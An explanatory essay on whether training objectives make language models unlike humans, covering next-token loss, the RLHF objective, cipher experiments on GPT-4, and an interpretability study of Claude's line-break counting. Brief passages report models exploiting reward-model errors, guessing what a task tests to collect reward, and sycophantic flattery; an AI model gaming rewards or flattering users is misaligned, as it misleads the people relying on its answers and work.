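# Do Training Objectives Make Language Models Permanently Unlike Humans?

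## What language models and people are each shaped to do

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text, including the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of existing text and then to produce replies that earn rewards. Evolution shaped people's bodies and brains, and each person then learns by seeing, touching, moving and dealing with other people. Researchers disagree about whether this difference in origin makes language models a permanently different kind of thing from people, and whether knowing a model's training helps an observer interpret what it writes.

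In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot from Anthropic, "Why do humans crave sugar?" Claude gave the standard explanation, that "our ancestors" evolved to seek sugar out because ripe fruit gave quick energy where calories were scarce, and also referred to "our bodies" and "our biology". The word "our" is inaccurate, since Claude has no ancestors and no body. It could be a turn of phrase the model picked up from human text, a sign that the system in some sense represents itself as human, or an empty courtesy like a doctor's "how are we feeling today". Choosing among these readings requires knowing what the training rewarded and how far that determines what goes on inside the model.

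### Predicting the next token

Before pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, developers split their text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual method, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a single new symbol. In the paper's example, the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, and then "ede" when e replaces dc. On internet text, this method produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

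Pre-training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives the tokens of a document up to some point and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the loss:

loss = −log₂ p(next token | tokens so far)

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced this loss. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens this way.

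Suppose a document reads "Humans crave sugar because our ancestors", and the model, given the first four words, assigns "our" a probability of 0.25. The loss is 2 bits. If it then assigns "ancestors" a probability of 0.5, that costs 1 bit more. The two words together had a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and −log₂ 0.125 is 3, the sum of the two losses, so the loss on a whole document is just the total over its tokens. Certainty about the right token would cost nothing, while a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, which makes confident mistakes expensive. (Engineers mostly use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

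Baptista and colleagues show that minimizing this loss on average means making the model's probabilities over whole texts as close as possible to those of the source of the training text. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, let alone whether it is true of whoever produces it. For example, people writing about diet often put "our" before "ancestors", so a model lowers its loss by predicting that they will.

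The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable. ML Frontiers' *The Objective Wars*, a history of training objectives, traces the prediction exercise back to Claude Shannon of Bell Labs. In 1951, he asked people to guess the next character of a passage from roughly the hundred before it, to measure how predictable English is rather than to train them. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated the uncertainty of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 for someone who knew only that there are 26 letters and a space.

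Psychologists who study reading call the same quantity surprisal. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) gives the same formula for it and lists predictability in this sense, along with word length and word frequency, as one of the "big three" predictors of how long readers spend on a word. According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word is a constant times its surprisal, plus a baseline. This shared measure does not establish that readers and language models share an objective. Cotterell (2026) points out in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that for any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisals fit it. The theory therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies, on grounds other than the reading times, which language model represents the reader.

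### Post-training and the reward

A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which has also had post-training, responds to the same prompt with Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

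Post-training covers everything that produces this change. Its first step usually keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on example dialogues, counting only the tokens in the replies. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes a whole reply, the reply receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements of which of two replies is better. In mathematics and programming, it may come from an automatic check of the answer. Either way, the model no longer has a given text to match, and the score applies to the reply as a whole.

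The usual objective for this phase is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's reply, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. E takes the average over prompts and over the model's own replies. π(y|x) is the probability that the model under training gives to reply y, and π₀ is the model at the start of the phase. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the replies that the new model writes, and is zero when the two agree. Pre-training reduces the same measure, with text in place of replies. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is there because a reward model contains errors, and training on its score alone could end up exploiting them.

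Lambert derives the best possible solution to this objective, and it bears directly on how much of the text predictor survives:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal result is the starting model with its odds reweighted by reward. Suppose the starting model finds two replies equally likely, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0. With β at 1, the ideal model gives the first reply 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 practically always. If two replies earn the same reward, the odds between them don't change, and a reply that the starting model could never have produced remains impossible. Two answers about sugar that differ only in writing "our ancestors" or "human ancestors" would probably earn much the same reward, so the odds between them would come from pre-training unless developers specifically trained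 the model to prefer one.

Most training on human preferences still used the penalty in 2026, but Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers dropped it, partly because checking answers is harder to exploit than scoring them with a reward model. DeepSeek-R1, which made this kind of training famous in January 2025, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pre-training. Lambert reports that the share has since grown considerably.

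*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different model rather than adding a removable filter to the old predictor.

### The two loops behind a person

Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, describes the human brain as the product of nested loops. The outer loop is evolution. Genes whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common, so over many generations evolution selects for reproduction, though nobody computes a score. The craving for sugar comes from this loop. It helped people who rarely found anything sweet, and it persists among people who can easily get sugar.

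A genome is too small to store the vocabulary of a native language or the look of a mother's face, so people have to learn such things. This learning is the second loop, and it happens within a single lifetime. It draws on the senses, which deliver a stream of sight, sound and touch that changes as the child moves. It also draws on rewards and punishments, such as food, pain and praise, which affect what the child does again. Children learn from other people too, who talk to them, correct them and give them something to copy.

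Researchers disagree about what the second loop optimises. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the main role to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Other researchers give it to reward, and the brain may contain several learning systems that optimise no common quantity. The claim that language models predict tokens while people do something else is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what people do.

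With two loops, it is also easy to compare the wrong things. A popular analogy compares next-token prediction to the evolutionary pressure to reproduce. The essay uses this analogy, with the caveat that it is slightly off because it matches a model's learning to human evolution. In Alexander's scheme, the company that designs the model corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Even this match is loose, because evolution has already organised a newborn's brain, while pre-training normally starts from random weights and so has to do some of what both loops do. Marks and colleagues think that chatbots are strikingly humanlike, but they still call chatbots' training "quite unlike" either evolution or human learning.

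### Objective, target, data, architecture and mechanism

The statement that a language model "was only trained to predict text" combines several claims. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the task a system is trained on, the examples it meets, and the machinery it works with, and illustrates each with a human weakness. Back pain comes from a change of task, since the mammalian spine evolved for life on four legs. The harmful taste for fatty food comes from a change of environment. The blind spot in each eye comes from the machinery, because the optic nerve has to leave the retina somewhere. To compare models with people, it helps to divide the task further, into the quantity that training pushes up or down and the thing that the system predicts.

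| | In a language model | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Probability of the next token; later, reward, often less a penalty for drift | Reproduction in the outer loop; disputed in the inner one |
| Target | A token | On predictive theories, mainly sensations |
| Data | Trillions of tokens, mostly human writing | One life's experience in one body |
| Architecture | Usually a transformer, a type of neural network | A brain with a body attached |
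| Learned mechanism | Whatever computation the trained weights carry out | Whatever the adult brain does |

A language model's training objective, architecture and data can vary separately. ML Frontiers describes a neural network that Yoshua Bengio trained in 2003 on next-word prediction, the same objective that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Bengio's network took in about five words at a time, had a far simpler architecture and was trained on far less text. Google's BERT, from 2018, shared the transformer architecture with OpenAI's first GPT model, but its training hid 15% of the tokens and had the model recover them from the words on both sides. ELECTRA, from 2020, also used a transformer, but its main network learned to judge whether each token in a passage was original or a substitute, rather than to predict words. Developers of programming models can teach a model to fill gaps by changing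 only the data. They move the middle of a file to its end and train on next-token prediction as before.

When a language model writes "our ancestors", the phrase comes at least as much from its training data, which people wrote about themselves, as from the objective of predicting that data. A model with the same objective and architecture, trained only on weather records, would never write it. An argument that next-token prediction leads directly to some trait of a chatbot may therefore really be an argument about human text.

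None of the four determines which mechanism a model learns. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then works out the answer. They argue that a model needs to have learned how to multiply to continue such a document reliably. Yet the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the digits of 9,716. A model that had memorised this product could score as well on it as a model that multiplied, and their results would differ only on products that were not in the first model's training data. The objective rewards the result, whatever the method, although with enough varied examples some methods no longer score well. Lin similarly argues that the phrase "just next-token predictors" accurately describes how base models are trained but is misleading as a complete account of the systems people use.

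There are three views of what follows from this. McCoy and colleagues hold that the pressure to predict internet text has a lasting effect on everything a model does, so we should study it as a distinct type of system and expect it to struggle when the right answer is improbable text. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the objective explains how a system came to exist but little about how it thinks, just as the pressure to reproduce explains little about how a person does a sum. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns to simulate human characters by predicting human text, and that the character users talk to, the Assistant, behaves in humanlike ways because post-training develops it from those characters.

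## The view that the objective leaves a lasting mark

Biologists often explain an animal's strengths and weaknesses by the problem its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it needs to remember where they are. Its relative the scrub jay relies much less on buried food. In 1989, Balda and Kamil found that nutcrackers did better than scrub jays on tests of spatial memory. McCoy and colleagues use this case to introduce what they call the teleological approach (from the Greek word for goal), which explains a system's strengths and weaknesses by the problem that shaped it.

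The weaknesses should appear where a system shaped for one job has to do another. Human back pain, a legacy of ancestors that walked on four legs, is one example. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot doing arithmetic as a next-word predictor being used to do sums, and looking for places where predicting words conflicts with getting the sums right.

McCoy and colleagues distinguish between task, examples and machinery, following the psychologist John Anderson, who defined the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, the full problem is to predict the next word of internet text using whatever a transformer can compute. They left post-training out of the analysis, guessing that pre-training shapes a model more because it lasts much longer.

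Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain that the approach suits AI because developers write down a model's training objective. An analysis can start from that objective, even though nobody can work out the model's abilities by inspecting its billions of weights. Biologists, by contrast, have to reconstruct the pressures on an animal's ancestors.

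### Why probability should matter when the answer is fixed

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja". Every coded message has exactly one right answer, which someone who knows the rule can find without knowing which sentences are common. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would still do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text.

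Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text. The second, the prior, is the candidate's probability as a piece of text, ignoring the code. If a model had mastered the cipher, the likelihood would be zero for every answer except the right one, and the prior would make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that precise, so several candidates usually have a likelihood above zero, and the prior helps decide between them.

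One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model with a decent but imperfect grasp of rot-13 finds that the coded text favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, while ordinary text favours the version with "own" by 100 to 1. The combined odds favour "own" by 5 to 1, so the model gets the answer wrong. If it had a better grasp of the cipher, and the coded text favoured "owl" by 1,000 to 1, "owl" would win by 10 to 1. These odds are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". In another sentence, about names that people "chanted" for security reasons, it decoded "chanted" as "changed".

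The same reasoning predicts that rare tasks will be harder than common ones of equal complexity. A model sees few examples of a rare task in training, so its likelihoods will be poor. If the odds for "owl" were only 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1 because the shift was unfamiliar, "own" would win by 50 to 1. Rare inputs should cause trouble too, but less often, because a model can usually apply what it has learned to new inputs. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors will look like those of a system that calculates a likelihood and a prior, not that the model actually does so.

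### The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. A short, fixed procedure solves most of them, whatever the words involved. The researchers chose tasks they expected the models to do badly on, because if a model makes no mistakes, its results can't show which cases are harder for it.

For the tasks that used sentences, the researchers took 100 from Global Voices, a news site. They had a language model swap in unlikely words, then shuffled the results to make even less probable strings. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and, after shuffling, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2, an older model, to estimate how probable each version was. They measured how common a task was by counting mentions of it in large collections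 of web text.

GPT-4's accuracy varied as follows:

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Task | Encoding in different versions of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Joining first letters or second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
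| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its versions differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. "And" becomes "andway" in the most common version and "andhay" in a rare one. Although this changes only one letter in a minority of words, GPT-4's accuracy tended to fall as the version became rarer.

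Ciphers give the best evidence on rare tasks. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, point out that how often a cipher appears doesn't depend simply on how complex it is. A larger shift takes more steps, but the most common shifts online are 1 and 3, which tutorials use, and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. It is hard to think of any measure of difficulty that would put 2 so far from both 1 and 3.

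The wrong answers also fit the theory. When GPT-4 was given a message about a university professor who founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model can barely decode a cipher, the likelihood hardly distinguishes one answer from another, so the prior largely determines the answer. A prior over internet text should then produce famous quotations.

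McCoy and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Models read text as tokens rather than letters, but both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly, so missing information about the letters in each token doesn't explain their failures. GPT-4 also wasn't generally bad at working in reverse. It sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often.

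Some results fit this view less well. Rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in the web text the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that its actual training data had a different mix. The probability of the input made little or no difference in most tasks, and in two of the counting tests the small effect was the opposite of what the view implies. The researchers had predicted that input would matter only sometimes, which is hard to refute. Their predictions about tasks and answers were easier to refute, and the results supported them much better.

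The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The broad pattern held, although Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare shifts well. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its decoding scores but left both effects in place. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared, but improbable answers were still harder for it.

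The experiments show that some tasks were harder than others for these models, not that models can't do them. McCoy and colleagues conclude from this that we should not evaluate language models as if they were people. If a person decodes one rot-13 message correctly, an examiner can reasonably assume that they know the rule and could use it with any other shift. The same assumption about GPT-4 would have been badly wrong. An ordinary rot-13 exam would not have exposed the mistake, because its answers would be natural sentences, on which the model did best.

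The researchers recommend working out which tasks are hard for a model, given its training, before asking how closely its difficulties resemble a person's. The model's own ratings were little help with this. After GPT-4 had failed fifteen questions of the kinds that were hard for it, the researchers asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, and it rated every one a 1.

### Karpathy's lists of pressures

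In *The space of minds* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues more broadly that animal intelligence occupies a small region in a large space of possible minds, because a very particular kind of optimisation produced it. He acknowledges that brains and transformers are also built differently and learn by different algorithms, and that an animal keeps learning while a model starts each session from fixed weights. He ranks the difference in optimisation pressure above all of these "because it dictates asymptotics".

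Asymptotics is the mathematical term for how something behaves in the long run. Karpathy doesn't expand on the phrase, but the idea seems to be that hardware and learning algorithms affect how fast a system improves, while the pressure determines what it improves towards. He lists the main pressures on each side and the behaviour that he thinks they produce:

| | Pressure | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
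| Animals | Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | A continuous sense of self, a drive for self-preservation |
| Animals | Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction; fear, anger and disgust |
| Animals | Life in groups | Reading other minds, bonding, telling allies from enemies |
| Animals | The need to explore as well as exploit | Curiosity, play, models of the world |
| Models | Imitating human text | Shape-shifting: the model can mimic any part of its training data |
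| Models | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | Guessing what the task is really testing, in order to collect the reward |
| Models | Companies keeping the versions that attract most daily users | Flattery and agreement, which researchers call sycophancy |

Karpathy also argues that animals have more even abilities than language models because their objectives differ. An animal faces many kinds of challenge, some of them from rivals, and failing at any one may kill it, so evolution favours all-round competence. A model doesn't die when it fails at a task such as counting the r's in "strawberry", so its abilities can be jagged, excellent where training was dense and poor at similar tasks where it wasn't.

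In an October 2025 interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), Karpathy called language models "ghosts or spirits" produced by imitating people's writing, though he thought developers could make them somewhat more animal-like. He also described using coding agents on nanochat, his unusually structured project. The agents kept misunderstanding the code because, he said, they had "too much memory" of how people usually do things on the internet. This looks like the "owl" mistake in real work, with the agents responding to a familiar version of the code instead of the one they were given.

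The essay is much weaker evidence than the experiments. Karpathy already knew about sycophancy and the strawberry problem when he derived them from the pressures, and it is easy to find a pressure that fits a known behaviour. McCoy and colleagues made predictions that could have failed, including which wrong word a model would produce.

If, as Karpathy argues, the pressure on a system determines what it becomes, then the traces of text prediction should fade as developers do more training on rewards, contrary to what McCoy and colleagues conclude. On his view, the difference from animals should last, because nothing on his list for models involves keeping a body alive. Someone could accept this claim and reject their claim about the marks of prediction, or the reverse.

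### Objective, data or architecture?

The 2024 journal article predicts that any system that models the distribution of text will be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically will be sensitive to how common a task is. The phrase "embers of autoregression" suggests a narrower cause, since autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words, would presumably show both effects without having been trained to predict the next word.

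For rare tasks, the training data look like a more direct cause than the objective. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, decoded messages with a shift of 3 better than those with other shifts, and English words better than nonsense. The paper attributes both results to contamination, meaning that the model's training data included similar material. This explanation is close to what McCoy and colleagues say about task frequency, but it identifies the training text as the cause.

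Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on ordinary web text and another on text in which all 25 shifts were equally common, keeping the objective and architecture the same. If the second model handled every shift equally well, the objective could not be the reason models do better on shifts of 1, 3 and 13. The teleological approach itself predicts that result, since it treats the training distribution as part of the problem. The 2023 experiments compared finished commercial models, so they could not vary one factor at a time.

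In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a model's prior directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which Caesar cipher shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each of the 26 possible shifts, including zero, a probability of about 4%. All three models had clear preferences. The larger of two Gemma 3 models from Google strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because Caesar himself used a shift of 3, while Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and towards larger shifts.

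This supports the Bayesian argument, which depends on models favouring some answers before they have any evidence. But the three models had different preferences even though all had learned to predict the next token. The objective may ensure that a model has a prior, but the prior's contents must come from something else, such as the training text, the model's size or post-training, which all three had also undergone.

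Another of GPT-4's failures is more closely linked to next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues asked it for the price of a pen if a pencil costs $2 more than the pen and the two cost $2.50 together. When asked to answer before explaining its reasoning, GPT-4 gave $1.25. Its explanation correctly priced the pencil at $2.25 but then subtracted 2 from 2.25 and got 1.25, matching the answer it had already given. When asked to reason first, it gave the correct price, 25 cents. A model that writes one token at a time can't go back and change an earlier one, and pre-training does not explicitly teach it to plan ahead. Reasoning before answering avoids much of the problem, so this effect of the objective depends on how people use the model.

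Other weaknesses may have several causes. GPT-4 scored 0% when McCoy and colleagues asked it to replace every letter in a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard. They attribute this to the model's lack of a body, which in their scheme would be an effect of the data, because the model had read about keyboards but never used one. But it scored only 12% when they told it which letter to substitute for which, so missing knowledge of keyboards can't be the whole explanation.

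The strawberry problem is similar. Karpathy attributes it to weak pressure to count letters, but it may instead arise because the model receives tokens rather than letters. The cause would then be how developers prepare the input. GPT-4 could spell nearly every word in the spelling test, which is evidence against the simplest version of this alternative. But the test doesn't show that counting letters was as easy for the model as listing them.

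### Whether people show the same marks

McCoy and colleagues did not run their tests on people, so they say they can't make strong claims about a difference in kind. Some of the effects certainly occur in people, who read probable sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised. In 2013, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi gave people the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and many took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding the "owl" sentence would often write "own" as well.

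They suspect the difference is one of degree. People can hold a rule in mind and apply it deliberately, whatever the shift and however strange the sentence, but they do this less reliably than one might think. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often misjudge 798 as odd.

In their own study, the researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% did. Across the main set of scenarios, people averaged 71%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose results best matched people's, averaged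 61% and had low accuracy in largely the same categories (a correlation of 0.89). The strongest models scored above the human average, but their results matched people's less closely.

The researchers also sorted the models' attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, by whether they responded more to a scenario's logical structure or to incidental content such as coffee or stew. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people more than switching off the structure-sensitive ones. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They could not run the same intervention on people, so they inferred the shared mechanism from similar behaviour.

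The study undermines the simple argument that a model must be unlike people because irrelevant details affect its answers. It is less informative about ciphers. Details in everyday life are usually relevant, so someone who hears about stew and a stove has good reason to imagine a pot being heated, but a model decoding a cipher has no comparable reason to read "bjy" as "own".

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) suggests that people also use statistical plausibility as a shortcut but can override it when the task demands. That ability could be a difference in kind between people and models. To test this, researchers could give both the same coded messages, tell them that some answers will be odd, and allow time for checking. A person who follows the rule might make more mistakes with larger shifts, because there is more counting to do, but should find a shift of 2 no harder than the shifts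 of 1 and 3 would lead us to expect. Most of their wrong letters should be close to the right ones in the alphabet. If models still drifted towards familiar sentences and people didn't, that would be good evidence that people have a form of control that the models lack.

People's control has limits too. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group of 70 people some of the scenarios twice. A wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time about 3.8 times more likely, and some participants defended their mistakes. But nobody had told them they were wrong. The result therefore shows how people answer by default, and doesn't establish what they could do if they tried.

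A fair test would also have to give people and models comparable tools. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people often solve formal problems with pen and paper, using procedures they learned at school. In informal tests, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could write and run computer code. They take this as support for their view, since solving the problem required something other than text prediction. But a person who decodes a message by writing out the alphabet also relies on something other than intuition about sentences. Comparing people who have a pencil with models that must answer at once would exaggerate the difference.

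## The view that the objective says little about how a system thinks

The "owl" errors show that learning to predict text affects which answers a model gets right. They don't show what a model does while it works on a problem, and Scott Alexander argues in an essay on Astral Codex Ten that the training objective doesn't reveal much about this either. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that chatbots go through post-training as well as next-token prediction. Commenters answered that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically predicts tokens. In his reply to them, Alexander doesn't contest this description, but he denies that it distinguishes models from people.

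### The argument from levels

Alexander's argument builds on his two loops and has roughly four premises:

1. The outer loop gave each system its ability to learn. In people this was evolution, which favours reproduction, and in language models it is companies seeking profit.
2. In the inner loop, each system learns mainly by prediction, the brain of sensations and the model of tokens.
3. Learning to predict well produces knowledge of the world and methods for solving problems.
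4. A person or a model can use that knowledge and those methods without thinking about reproduction, profit or prediction.

If these are right, a language model is a next-token predictor only in the sense in which a person is a next-sensation predictor.

Alexander illustrates the third premise with a tiger. Knowing that tigers pounce and bite helps a brain predict what a tiger will look, sound and feel like in the next few seconds. A brain that keeps reducing its prediction errors should therefore learn about tigers, as well as which sensations tend to follow which.

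The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is illustrated with arithmetic. Evolution shaped the brain of a person doing a sum, but the person is thinking about carrying the one, not about having children. Nor are they thinking that a right answer leads to good grades, a good job, enough money to survive and, eventually, children. The same goes for the inner loop. Alexander suggests, in what he admits is an oversimplification, that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". An adult doing a sum is still not trying to predict a teacher. By the same reasoning, a model that answers "six" need not have worked out how often the token "ix" turns up near the token "ree".

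People can even act against what evolution selected for. A monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce. Evolution gave people drives and abilities that used to lead to reproduction, rather than a constant aim to reproduce.

The second premise depends on predictive coding, which is disputed, but the reply to Piper's commenters does not depend on it. If selection for reproduction could produce creatures that do arithmetic, then a system's objective can differ completely from what the system does when it solves a problem. Alexander needs predictive coding only for the stronger claim that people and models match level by level.

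### "Justaism"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar argument more cautiously in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They use the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's word "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism") for dismissing language models as "just" something simple without specifying what ability they lack. They reply that if a model can't think because its objective is only to predict the next token, then people are "just next-child producers". Hardly anyone accepts this about people, so the mistake must be assuming that a simple objective can only produce a simple system.

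*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, comes close to the argument that defenders of this view reject. Its title refers to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as stitching together word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. The essay describes training as adding entries to a "statistical word ledger", which the finished model consults whenever it writes, and concludes that models "simply squawk". It also assumes that there is no conscious creature in the servers, which is a separate matter. The training objective doesn't imply that a model learns to write by consulting such a ledger.

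A critic who wants to be consistent can accept the same conclusion about people. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post that separates seven claims people make with the parrot label, the AI researcher Yann LeCun does something like this when he denies that humans are general reasoners. Other critics have to identify a difference between the two objectives that matters for thinking. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured intermediate goals that require thought. But they say a model could acquire such goals in another way, for example by learning to model the motives of the people who wrote its training text, though they don't show that this happens. They argue only that the objective doesn't prove models lack cognition, without defining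 cognition or claiming that models have it.

Hussain and colleagues give a similar answer to the claim that a language model is "just a machine". If cognition is human by definition, the claim is true but uninformative. Biologists have also found it useful to attribute abilities once considered uniquely human to other animals. A more moderate critic could ask for strong evidence because people readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues accept this danger but also point to the opposite one, treating human thought as too special for anything else to have.

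Lin's *Six misconceptions* focuses on the whole product rather than the model inside it. GeneGPT, for example, connected a programming model to the online databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Lin reports that it scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The predictor was unchanged, so its pre-training objective evidently did not set the limit on what the whole system could do. This is a good reason to test products as people use them, but it is weak evidence about how the model thinks, because the databases supplied the facts.

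### How Claude decides where to end a line

Someone has to look inside a model to find out whether it uses a ledger. Alexander's example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction.

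People writing a birthday card can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives a list of numbers that stand for tokens. The list doesn't show how many characters a token contains or where the margin is. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, estimate the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

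In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the correct next token is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters. The two lines are equally long and differ only in the atomic number, so the model needs some chemistry as well as counting to predict the next token.

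The researchers traced the character count to the activations, the numbers the model computes at each position in the text. In the first layer, five attention heads each produce a rough estimate, based on about four characters per token and a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Together, the five estimates account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and heads in the next layer make the estimate more accurate.

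The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie mostly in six dimensions, where they form a winding curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Similar counts are close together on the curve. The model could instead have stored the count as a single quantity that grows along the line, or used a separate dimension for each possible count.

A curve makes it easier to detect the margin, as a simplified version with a circle shows. Suppose that each character moves the count 2 degrees around the circle, and that line widths have positions on the circle in the same way. An attention head compares two points by taking their inner product, which on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first turns the count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters, the result is

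cos( 2° × (count + 8 − width) )

With 42 characters written and a width of 50, this is cos 0°, or 1, the highest possible value. With 20 written, it is cos 44°, or about 0.72. For any width, the value peaks 8 characters before the margin. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would rise with both and have no peak near the margin.

On a plain circle, being one character off lowers the result only from 1 to 0.9994, which would be hard to detect. The extra bends in Claude's six-dimensional curve keep neighbouring counts further apart. Claude also uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

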